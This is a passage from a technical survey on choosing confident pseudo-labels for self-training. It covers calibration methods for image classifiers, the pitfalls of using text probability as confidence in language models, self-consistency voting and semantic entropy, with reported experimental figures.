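| Confident ones with low uncertainty | 8.14% | 6.36% |

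With 1,000 gold labels, improving the calibration reduced the error by 2.8 points, and selecting by uncertainty reduced it by another 5.5. Rizve and colleagues describe their method as choosing a subset of labels on which the network is better calibrated, and show that the ECE of the selected labels falls as the uncertainty limit gets stricter. Put differently, the variation between runs helps to separate correct labels from wrong ones with similar probabilities, which applying an increasing function to the probabilities could not do.

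The method also works without dropout. Measuring how much the prediction varied between randomly altered copies of the image worked almost as well, with an error of 8.28%. *An Uncertainty-Aware Pseudo-Label Selection Framework using Regularized Conformal Prediction* (2023) measures uncertainty by having the classifier return a set of plausible classes instead of just one.

Liu, He and Liu (2026), in *CoVar*, get extra information from a single run by looking at the probabilities of the other classes. If a photograph has a probability of 0.90 for cat, the remaining 0.10 could all belong to fox or be split evenly between fox and dog. CoVar treats the even split as more reliable, because cat then has no strong rival. It scores a prediction by a cost, where lower is better:

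cost = −log p + (K − 1)² / (2(1 − p)) × v

Here p is the top probability, K is the number of classes, and v is the variance of the remaining probabilities. The even split has a cost of 0.105. Putting all of the remainder on fox raises the cost to 0.155, the same as for an evenly split prediction with a top probability of 0.86. The cost therefore favours the even split, whereas temperature scaling with a T of 2 favoured the photograph above with a single strong rival.

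Liu and colleagues derive the formula by comparing each prediction with an ideal one in which every other class has the same tiny probability. The preference for an even split is therefore partly built into the ideal, and only experiments can show whether this preference leads to better labels. They tested the formula on image segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. In one experiment on PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard dataset for this task, a quarter of the training images had gold labels. The score below measures how much the predicted and true regions overlap, with 100 as a perfect match.

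| Pseudo-labels used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Probability above 0.95 and accepted by CoVar | 78.9 |
| All with probability above 0.95 | 77.2 |
| All accepted by CoVar | 79.8 |
| Probability above 0.95, accepted by CoVar, or both | 78.5 |

Adding the confident labels that CoVar had rejected lowered the score by 1.7 points, so some labels with confidence above 0.95 did more harm than good. Adding the less confident labels that CoVar had accepted raised it by 0.9 points. That gain is less certain, because Liu and colleagues report a score of 77.97 for a threshold of 0.95 in another comparison on the same data, 0.8 points higher than in this one.

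### Does better calibration improve training?

*On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Loh, Dangovski and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on CIFAR-100 with FixMatch, the method that pairs weakly and strongly altered images, trained at different thresholds. Runs with a lower ECE tended to have higher accuracy. Loh and colleagues caution that the trend is noisy because changing the threshold affects coverage and purity as well as calibration.

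A more direct way to target calibration is to replace the network's last layer with a Bayesian one, which has a probability distribution over weights instead of fixed weights. The program draws several sets of weights, makes a prediction with each, and uses the average as the pseudo-label. With 400 gold labels, this raised FixMatch's accuracy from 56.4% to 59.0% and lowered its ECE from 0.366 to 0.331. With 10,000, the ECE fell from 0.147 to 0.139, but accuracy stayed at 78.1%.

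The Bayesian version also replaces the 0.95 threshold with selection by rank, keeping the share of each batch whose predictions vary least between draws, up to 75% on CIFAR-100. Ranking doesn't need calibrated probabilities, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from calibration. In the run with the paper's largest gain, from 44.0% to 59.7% with a related method called UDA, Loh and colleagues also made the pseudo-labels much softer, which makes the cause of that gain even harder to isolate.

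A fall in ECE alongside a rise in accuracy is also weak evidence that better calibration makes a model more accurate, because anything that raises an overconfident network's accuracy while leaving its confidence about the same will lower its ECE. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. For FixMatch with 400 labels, this implies an average confidence of about 93.0% before the change (56.4 accuracy + 36.6 ECE) and 92.1% after it (59.0 + 33.1). The rise in accuracy therefore accounts for 2.6 of the 3.5 points by which ECE fell.

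Mishra and colleagues compared FixMatch and two of its successors with networks trained only on the gold labels. The pseudo-labelling methods were more accurate but worse calibrated. The loss is the likely cause. After early training, the network predicted the same class for both altered copies of more than 80% of the selected images. For those images, the loss is −log of the top probability for the strongly altered copy, so training raises the network's confidence in the class it already predicts, whether or not that class is right.

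This pressure is strong even when the network is unsure. With two classes and a top probability of 0.55, the slope of −log p is about 1.8, while the slope of the prediction's entropy, which some other methods minimize, is only 0.2. Mishra and colleagues therefore add a penalty when the raw score of the top class exceeds the others by too much. On CIFAR-100 with 200 gold labels, this cut FixMatch's error rate from 31.28% to 27.57% and its ECE from 27.77% to 21.56%.

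Across three methods and six combinations of dataset and label count, the penalty lowered the ECE in all 18 cases and the error rate in 16. One exception was FixMatch on STL-10 with 40 labels, where the ECE fell from 10.27% to 7.83% while the error rate rose from 16.13% to 17.55%. With three runs per case, many of these differences are within the usual variation between runs. Mishra and colleagues also found that MixMatch, an older method, was surprisingly well calibrated even though its error rates were typically 10 to 24 points higher than those of the methods with the penalty, so a well-calibrated model can still have a high error rate.

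Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues (2023) put temperature scaling inside the self-training loop in *Enhancing Self-Training Methods*. They chose the temperature by its ECE on labelled validation images, then used the same images to find the cut-off that best separated correct labels from wrong ones. Compared with a fixed threshold on uncalibrated probabilities, accuracy rose from 86.56% to 88.52% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.47% to 69.84% on CIFAR-100. But they also changed how they sampled examples for each batch, and the new sampling without a threshold reached 87.95% and 69.53%. The calibrated cut-off therefore added about 0.6 and 0.3 points.

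Calibration has no obvious benefit in this design, since a cut-off chosen on labelled data adjusts to any scale. Temperature could still matter by reordering the examples or changing the soft labels that the next model trains on.

### When labelled and unlabelled data differ

All of this assumes that calibration measured on labelled data also holds for the unlabelled data used for selection. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that their training, validation and test examples come from the same distribution. Unlabelled data are often collected more loosely. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), an earlier comparison of many methods found that both accuracy and calibration deteriorate when the data distribution shifts. In the extreme case, an unlabelled image belongs to none of the known classes, as some do in STL-10, so every label the model could assign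 is wrong, whatever its score.

One way to remove the difference is to take the gold labels from a random sample of the unlabelled pool. A score that is calibrated on a held-out part of that sample should then be about as well calibrated on the rest of the pool. Most of the experiments above come close to this, because researchers took a standard dataset and hid most of its labels. Their measurements are therefore trustworthy, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the labelled and unlabelled data differ. A small sample also gives an imprecise estimate. If 50 held-out examples pass the threshold and the true purity is 90%, the measured purity will typically be off by about four points. The estimate also goes out of date, because calibration can worsen from one round of training to the next.

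Another answer is to select pseudo-labels by their confidence rank instead of the score itself. If a shift makes the model overconfident about everything to a similar degree, the ranking may stay the same, and the most confident 10% may still be the most accurate 10%. This isn't guaranteed, because a model could be most confident about the images it has never learned to recognize.

Some methods are meant to make selection less sensitive to differences between labelled and unlabelled examples. Rodemann and colleagues judge each pseudo-label under several models, and say their approach is meant to handle shifts in the inputs, among other problems. Rizve and colleagues chose their thresholds on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and used the same uncertainty limits for other datasets, including one of videos. With gold labels for 20% of the videos, their method raised accuracy from 33.5% to 39.4%,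 while plain pseudo-labelling reached 37.0%. The limits apparently don't need retuning for every dataset, but in each case the labelled and unlabelled examples came from the same collection.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues mixed 42,000 unlabelled images from the ten CIFAR-10 classes with 42,000 from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, so half of the pool had no correct label. Their method reached 92.62% accuracy on the ten classes, compared with 94.21% in a similar experiment without the CIFAR-100 images. Filtering out images that lay far from all ten classes in a separately learned representation raised accuracy to 93.12%. These figures come from single runs, but they suggest that many images from other classes need not ruin self-training when the model starts with 4,000 gold labels.

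## Why the probability of a text is not confidence in its answer

A threshold needs a number for every output. For a language model, the most obvious number is the probability of the whole text, which is the product of its token probabilities:

P(text | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the text, including the marker that ends it. Programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities because the product of hundreds of probabilities is too small to store accurately. At a temperature of 1, the product is the probability that the model would write exactly this text in reply to x. To select pseudo-labels, we need the probability that the answer in the text is correct, which can be very different.

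### Length

Each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 50-token worked solution has a probability of 0.005. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the short answer and discard the worked solution, regardless of which was right.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find an English-to-German translation model's most probable output for each of 2,169 test sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, and nearly all of those longer than 40 tokens, this output was the shortest possible text, an empty translation containing only the end marker. Translation programs rarely return an empty translation because they normally use an approximate search, which compares a few candidates at a time and misses the empty one. The approximate search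 scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, while the exact search scored 2.1.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran the same kind of search on language models, using 1,000 instructions. With LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model not trained to follow instructions, the most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. With two versions that were trained to follow instructions, it was empty for 16% and 7.7%.

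Better training evidently helps, but Yoshida and colleagues show that even a perfect model could have this problem. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, and one training example in a trillion has one of ten bad outputs, such as an empty text, in place of the abstract. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would give each good abstract a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ and each bad output about 10⁻¹³. It would almost always sample a good abstract, even though its most probable output would be a bad one. Each good abstract has a low probability only because there are so many other good ones.

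### Averaging over tokens

The usual fix, length normalization, divides the sum of the log-probabilities by the number of tokens. Converted back from logarithms, this average is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both the 5-token and the 50-token text. Stahlberg and Byrne found that normalization restored translations to about the right length. They tried it on about half of the test sentences, where exact search scored 36.4 with normalization and 27.2 without, while the ordinary approximate search scored 37.0.

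Averaging token probabilities can hide the one token that matters. Suppose that 49 tokens of an answer are routine words with a probability of 0.99, and the fiftieth is the decisive number, with a probability of 0.10. The geometric mean is about 0.95, which is higher than for a 50-token text in which every token has a probability of 0.90. The answer looks safe because of the routine words, even though the number may be little better than a guess. The plain product doesn't fix this, because it is also higher for the first text, at about 0.06 compared with 0.005 for the second.

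The average log-probability of a text can also be high when the text is useless. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, studied maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The average tended to be higher for responses that never reached an answer. These responses often repeated themselves or stopped early.

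Averaging does not fully remove the effect of length either. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured several scores on translations, summaries and maths solutions. Longer outputs looked less certain under the plain product of token probabilities and more certain under the per-token averages. For translations, both trends were misleading, since quality hardly changed with length. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, longer solutions were less often correct, probably because harder problems take more steps.

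Length can carry useful information, and correcting for it may discard that information. On three sets of maths problems, *TokUR* (2025) found that averaging the log-probability over tokens lowered its AUROC, and that simply scoring shorter solutions higher was competitive. Vashurin and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length, then subtract the prediction. Where quality depends on length, they add the trend in quality back, but estimating that trend requires examples of known quality, and self-training has few of these.

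### Wording

Suppose a model gives these probabilities to replies to the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?"

| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| Jane Austen | 0.30 |
| George Eliot | 0.25 |
| Mary Ann Evans | 0.20 |
| It was George Eliot | 0.10 |
| All other texts | 0.15 |

Mary Ann Evans was George Eliot's real name, so three of the texts give the right answer, with a total probability of 0.55. The most probable single text is still "Jane Austen". A program that used it as the pseudo-label would train the model on the wrong answer, even though the model assigns more probability to the right one.

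Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe this as different wordings competing for a limited amount of probability. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but "bathtub", which isn't on the list, takes much of the probability. In another example, GPT-3 correctly chooses "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chooses "Canada" if "USA" is rewritten as "U.S. of A."

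The quantity to compare is the probability of a meaning:

P(meaning | x) = sum of P(text | x) over all texts with that meaning

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues write out this sum in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) and note that the full list of texts is rarely known. Holtzman and colleagues avoid needing the list by dividing the probability of each option by its probability after a generic prompt such as "the answer is:". This raises the score of options that are rare in any context. With the largest GPT-3 model, this method improved accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 61.0% to 66.7%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage, its accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 57.6% for the plain probability and 77.2% for the average log-probability.

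Wiegreffe and colleagues found a simpler remedy for multiple-choice questions, which is to list the options in the prompt. Suppose the two most likely options then have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35. All other texts share at most 0.10, so even if all of them were synonyms of the second option, its total would only reach 0.45. When the prompt also included two worked examples, competition between wordings could have changed the choice in at most 5% of cases for models trained to follow instructions. The problem remains for requests without a list of options, which make up most requests to a language model.

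Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about fact can look the same. Imagine one model that has ten ways of saying "George Eliot", each with a probability of 0.10, and another that has ten different authors, each with one wording and a probability of 0.10. Any text that either model writes has a probability of 0.10. The first model gives its answer a total of 1, and the second gives its answer 0.10. When each text has only one meaning, its probability splits into two factors:

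P(text | x) = P(meaning | x) × P(wording | meaning, x)

For "George Eliot" in the table, this is 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) makes a similar point, that the probability of any sentence depends on both its message and how the writer expresses it. Only the probability of the message matters for selecting pseudo-labels, and it can't be determined from the probability of one text. Semantic entropy, a score computed after grouping samples by meaning, is one attempt to isolate it.

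### Many derivations of one answer

When a model reasons before it answers, the texts to add up are whole derivations. For the birdseed problem, where the right answer is 90 cups, the sum is:

P(90 | question) = sum over derivations r of P(r | question) × P(90 | question, r)

Even one route to 90 cups can be phrased in countless ways, so nobody can list every derivation. Stahlberg and Byrne note that with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more possible 20-word texts than atoms in the observable universe.

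For a single sample, the probability of the final answer alone is P(answer | question, r), the chance of the answer given the reasoning r already written. This probability mostly reflects whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, not whether the reasoning is right. If a sample wrongly gives February 29 days, its reasoning will contain "31 + 31 + 29 = 91", so "91 cups" will probably follow with a probability near 1.

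The answer tokens still seem to carry some information about whether the answer is correct. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored the reasoning, the closing summary and the final answer separately. For four of five models, the score on the answer tokens best separated correct from incorrect responses to the same question.

Adding up the probabilities of every wording of an answer, or estimating that sum by repeated sampling, would give the model's probability for the answer, but that probability could still be badly calibrated. Holtzman and colleagues point out that language models learn what people are likely to write, and a popular misconception may be more likely than the truth.

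### Partly correct answers and questions without one

So far each answer has been either right or wrong, but a long reply can be partly right. Suppose it contains ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole reply is correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, while the expected share of true claims is 95%. Both numbers are calibrated, but for different events. With a threshold of 0.9, the reply would be discarded under the first measure and kept under the second, so whoever sets the threshold must first decide what counts as correct.

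Translations and summaries are usually better or worse rather than right or wrong, so Vashurin and colleagues tested how well uncertainty ranks outputs by quality instead of measuring calibration. They rejected the least certain outputs step by step and recorded how the average quality of the rest changed, on a scale where a random order scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. This test doesn't require dividing outputs into correct and incorrect, but it still needs an agreed measure of quality.

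For an essay or a piece of personal advice, there may be no agreed event that counts as "correct", and without one, calibration has no meaning. People can substitute a narrower event, such as "contains no factual errors" or "most readers prefer it to the alternative", but these select different texts. The probability of the text is an especially poor guide here because there are so many good replies. In the experiments by Yoshida and colleagues, when LLaMA's most probable reply was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer. For the two instruction-trained versions, the prompts whose most probable reply was empty were generally open-ended.

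### Scores from token probabilities

Researchers still use token probabilities as confidence scores, because they cost almost nothing to record while the model writes. Kang and colleagues define the main ones, each averaged over all positions in the text:

- **Average log-probability** is the mean of log p for the tokens in the text. It measures how expected those tokens were. Perplexity is e to the power of minus this average, so it ranks texts in the same way, with low values meaning high confidence.
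- **Entropy** is −Σ p log p, summed over every token that could have come next. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and low entropy counts as high confidence.
- **Self-certainty** is −(1/V) Σ log(V × p), summed over the same tokens, where V is the size of the vocabulary. It measures how far the probabilities are from being equal.

Entropy gives most weight to the probable tokens, whereas self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, so it depends heavily on how improbable the unlikely tokens are. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the two can disagree:

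| Probabilities of the next token | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.40 | 1.27 |
| 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.70 | 3.57 |

In the second row, the model is evenly split between two tokens. Its entropy is higher, as expected, but so is its self-certainty, because the other two tokens are almost impossible.

Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty by sampling several solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and choosing the solution with the highest score. With 8 samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 54.6%, compared with 49.1% for taking the first usable answer and 58.6% for taking the most frequent one. With 64 samples, accuracy was 56.7% for self-certainty and 63.4% for the most frequent answer. In these tests, the score gave some information about correctness, but less than counting answers did. *Improving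 reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) instead used self-certainty to choose each reasoning step as the model wrote, and in several cases matched or beat the most frequent answer with a similar amount of computation.

These scores are better at identifying easy questions than right answers. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are right and all ten score 1, while only one response to the second is right and all ten score 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across the twenty responses but 0.5 within each question, because equal scores can't separate right responses from wrong ones. They also tested four scores with five reasoning models on maths and science questions, and all four ranked questions by difficulty better than they ranked responses to the same question. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open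 model from OpenAI, the ranking of responses was close to chance. Such a score may help to choose which questions to train on, but it is much less useful for choosing between two conflicting answers.

Zhou and colleagues also found that digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher average certainty scores than ordinary words. Later pieces of a word scored higher than the first piece, presumably because the start of a word largely determines the rest. A response full of formulas can therefore score well even if the formulas are wrong. Leaving out the later word pieces didn't consistently improve the ranking.

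*Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested whether the scores depend on the logic of a solution. Kim and Kim sampled ten solutions per question and chose the one with the highest score. Then they recalculated the scores with each reasoning step hidden from later steps, so that a step could no longer score badly for contradicting an earlier one. Averaged over five benchmarks, the accuracy of the chosen solutions fell only from 51.8% to 50.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 32.0% to 29.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly measure fluency.

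That may be slightly too strong. Qwen's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 52.0% to 45.5%, so the connections between steps seem to matter there. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was above 95% with or without the hidden steps, which suggests that most samples were right and the choice between them made little difference.

Another method scores the weakest part of a solution instead of the average. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) averages confidence over a sliding window and uses the lowest average, on the grounds that a run of doubtful tokens such as "wait" can lead to errors later. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this with windows of 2,048 tokens on 8,000 solutions from a small reasoning model. The AUROC below compares solutions to the same problem.

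| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence in any window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shorter solutions first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest confidence, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

The lowest confidence value in a solution mostly measured the solution's length. A longer solution has more chances to dip in confidence, so its minimum tends to be lower even if its typical confidence is the same. Mallappa used one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare, so larger models might give a different result. Dips may not even be a bad sign, since *ThinkRouter* (2026) found that reasoning that ended in a wrong answer usually had fewer low-confidence steps. That paper studied latent reasoning, where a model passes on internal vectors instead of written tokens.

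Calibration can also get worse as a solution goes on. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that the ECE of token probabilities rose from 0.186 at the first reasoning step to 0.312 at the eighth. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) reports more favourable results, with average correlations of 0.22 to 0.61 between token-level scores and accuracy. But it calculated these correlations after sorting the outputs into bins by score, and averaging within bins usually makes a relationship look stronger than it is for single outputs.

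### Speech recognition

Speech recognition also turns an input into a long text, but it avoids some of these difficulties. A recording normally has one correct transcript, so the probability isn't split among several correct wordings, and people can count the errors. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra words per 100 words of the correct transcript.

Selection by token probability can work reasonably well in speech recognition when combined with other filters. In *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Kahn, Lee and Hannun (2020) first removed transcripts that looped over the same phrase or never finished, then ranked the rest by average log-probability. Training on pseudo-labels substantially improved the accuracy of their baseline model, and they describe the filtering as one of the keys to their approach. The separate filter for loops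 makes sense because repetitive text can have a high average probability.

Some speech systems do not select pseudo-labels by confidence. *slimIPL* (Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues) trained a model on its own transcripts while the model continued to produce new ones. Parts of the audio were hidden during training, much as FixMatch distorts images. With 10 hours of labelled speech, the word error rate on difficult recordings fell from 52.4% to 14.7%, and with 100 hours it fell from 16.8% to 7.5%. The method needs a store of transcripts from earlier versions of the model. Without this store, training with 10 hours of labelled speech broke down, and the paper reports that in such failures the transcripts became empty.

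The model divides a recording into short frames and gives each frame a probability for every letter and for a "blank". Over twelve frames, "cat" might be two frames of "c", three blanks, two of "a", four of "t" and a blank. Many other sequences spell "cat", and the probability of the transcript is the sum of the probabilities of all of them, just as the probability of an answer is a sum over derivations. Finding the transcript with the largest sum is impractical, so slimIPL takes the most probable letter or blank in each frame, merges repeats and deletes the blanks.

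*Continuous Soft Pseudo-Labeling in ASR* (Likhomanenko, Collobert and colleagues, 2023) compared this shortcut with a wider search that comes closer to the sum. With 100 hours of labelled speech, the error rates on difficult recordings were almost equal, at 8.0% and 7.9%. With 10 hours, the error rate was 18.8% for the shortcut and 16.8% for the search, so a closer approximation of the sum seems to help more when the model is weaker.

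Likhomanenko and colleagues also tried soft labels, which keep the probabilities for every frame instead of one transcript. They expected the extra information to help, but training diverged, and the probability of the blank rose until it dominated every frame. A larger store of old labels stabilized training with 100 hours of labelled speech, but the error rate of 9.0% was worse than with single transcripts. With 10 hours, training on soft labels alone failed completely. They suspect that the loss for soft labels treats each frame separately, so nothing makes the frames fit together into a sensible transcript.

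Training on randomly sampled transcripts was as stable as training on the most probable ones. The transcripts were sampled by drawing a letter or blank in each frame, in proportion to its probability at a low temperature. The error rates were 8.0% with 100 hours and 18.5% with 10 hours. Random transcripts also reflect the model's uncertainty, but each gives the model one complete sequence to learn from.

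## Agreement among repeated samples as confidence

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all the derivations that end in "90 cups", but repeated sampling gives an estimate of the total. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Draw m samples for the same prompt, such as ten solutions to the birdseed problem.
2. Extract the final answer from each sample, typically with a short program that looks for a phrase like "The answer is".
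3. Group equal answers.
4. Find the largest group. Its answer is the majority answer, even if the group holds less than half of the samples, and its share of the samples is the agreement.

If eight of the ten solutions end in 90 cups, one in 91 and one in 45, the majority answer is 90 cups and the agreement is 0.8.

Each derivation is sampled with its own probability, so the chance that a sample ends in 90 is the total probability of all derivations that end in 90. On average, the share of samples that end in 90 equals this total, so we can estimate it without listing the derivations.

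Agreement tends to be slightly higher than the model's actual probability of giving the chosen answer, because it is the share of whichever answer was most common in the samples. If the model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, ten samples usually split unevenly, and the larger group makes up 62% of them on average.

### Voting

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 answers per question and used the majority answer as the model's final answer, a method they called self-consistency. With Google's PaLM-540B, this raised accuracy on the school math problems in GSM8K to 74.4%, from 56.5% with greedy decoding. Current models solve nearly all of these problems, so the figures are now mainly useful for comparing methods.

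One such comparison tested whether token probabilities improve the vote. Weighting each sample by the probability of its whole text cut accuracy to 59.9%, presumably because a few solutions then outweighed all the others. Weighting by the per-token average gave 74.1%, almost the same as an unweighted vote, because the averages hardly differed between samples.

The vote depends only on the final answers. In one example, the question was whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. Greedy decoding gave "yes", while two of the samples gave the correct answer, "no". One of those two samples cited slightly wrong population figures. A correct majority answer can therefore come with faulty reasoning, which matters if the whole solution becomes training data.

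Wang and colleagues (2022) also found that agreement on GSM8K correlated strongly with accuracy, and suggested using low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

### Sampling error

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the probability that the model assigns to an answer. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for this probability, calculated by Wilson's method, which assume that the samples are independent and that the answer was fixed in advance.

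| Samples with the answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 32 of 40 | 0.65 to 0.89 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many samples, and each sample costs a full run of the model.

This error affects which labels are selected. With ten samples and a threshold of 0.8, an answer with a true probability of 0.6 passes 17% of the time, while one with a true probability of 0.9 fails 7% of the time. If the pool contains many questions whose answers have a true probability near 0.6, a sizable share of the selected labels will have passed by chance.

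The intervals measure how precisely the samples estimate the model's own probability of giving an answer. They don't measure calibration, which is how closely that probability matches the chance that the answer is correct.

### How well calibrated agreement is

*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on nine reasoning datasets, drawing 40 samples per question. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the datasets and five prompt styles. The last column uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence score. These probabilities were not available for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

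| Model | ECE of agreement | ECE of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.179 | 0.482 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.153 | 0.391 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.118 | 0.247 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.144 | 0.322 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 0.174 | 0.383 |
| Codex | 0.117 | 0.189 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.205 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.115 | – |

Agreement was better calibrated than token probabilities for every model where the two could be compared, and usually better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. But its average calibration error of 0.12 to 0.21 is still large if the threshold is used to estimate the purity of the selected labels.

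The ECE also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For GPT-4, it was 0.064 on maths word problems but 0.454 on CLUTRR, where the model has to work out how two people in a short story are related. Agreement on CLUTRR was almost certainly too high, since scores that run lower than agreement had a smaller error there. Someone who applied a threshold chosen on maths problems to CLUTRR would accept many wrong answers.

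Larger LLaMA models were better calibrated, and writing out the reasoning before answering improved calibration for most models. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make calibration worse, but the evidence is a single pair of Mistral models. In tests with GPT-3.5-turbo, three to five samples gave a clear improvement, and more than 15 to 20 added little.

Agreement ignores how the remaining samples are distributed, so Lyu and colleagues tried two alternatives. The first is the gap between the shares of the two most frequent answers. The second uses the entropy of the shares p₁ to pₖ of the k different answers:

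entropy score = 1 − (−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k

Both are high when the samples agree, as these examples with ten samples show:

| Sizes of the groups | Agreement | Gap | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 8, 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

In the first row, another ten samples could easily produce a different majority answer, while in the second, no other answer comes close to the leading one. Agreement is 0.50 in both rows, but the gap clearly differs. In the experiments, no score was best for every model. Agreement did best for Codex and most of the open models, while the other two scores did better for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, where the differences were small.

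### Grouping answers by meaning

A program can easily check whether two numbers are equal, but comparing free-text answers requires another test. The best-known one counts two answers as the same if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Either a small model trained to recognize entailment or a general language model does the checking. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), for example, prompts a language model with the question and two answers to classify whether the first answer entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

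Once the samples are in groups, the agreement is again the share of the largest group. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses all the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c), summed over the groups c

In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of samples in group c. Another version weights each sample by the probability the model gave it. The resulting score is zero if all samples mean the same thing and rises as they spread across more groups, so a selection rule would keep the questions with low scores.

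Ten sampled answers to "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" might include three of "Jane Austen", three of "George Eliot", two of "Mary Ann Evans", one of "It was George Eliot" and one of "Charlotte Brontë". Comparing the exact texts gives five groups, a tie for first place and an entropy of 1.50. Comparing meanings gives six samples for Eliot, three for Austen and one for Brontë, so the majority answer is correct, the agreement is 0.6 and the entropy falls to 0.90. This only works if the judge treats "Mary Ann Evans" and "George Eliot" as the same person.

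Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, mostly with answers about a sentence long. They drew ten samples per question and measured how well the score predicted the model's mistakes. AUROC averaged 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer. The version that only counts samples performed about as well as the one that uses the model's probabilities, so the method also works when those probabilities aren't available.

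Farquhar and colleagues designed the score to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might answer KRAS G12C, the right protein variant, in some samples and KRAS G12D in others. The score does not catch errors the model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

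### Answers that match only in part

Two-way entailment is a yes-or-no test, but many pairs of answers fall somewhere in between. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers went into separate groups and the question looked uncertain, even though the samples agreed for most purposes.

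Extra detail can cause larger errors. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a test that asked for the capital of Australia. Several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented history or statistics. No short answer entails those additions, so the entropy was near its maximum even though almost every sample named the same city. Extracting a brief answer from each sample before comparing them solved the problem. Agreement works for maths because of the same step, which requires a question with a brief answer.

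Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured such failures on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers, scoring similarity from low to high with 1 as the maximum:

| Pair of answers | Judge | Average similarity | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct, very different lengths | Entailment model | 0.29 | High |
| Correct sentence and bare name | Entailment model | 0.27 | High |
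| Same text with the key fact changed | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | Low |
| Contradictory, with the same ending | Language model's internal state | 0.87 | Low |

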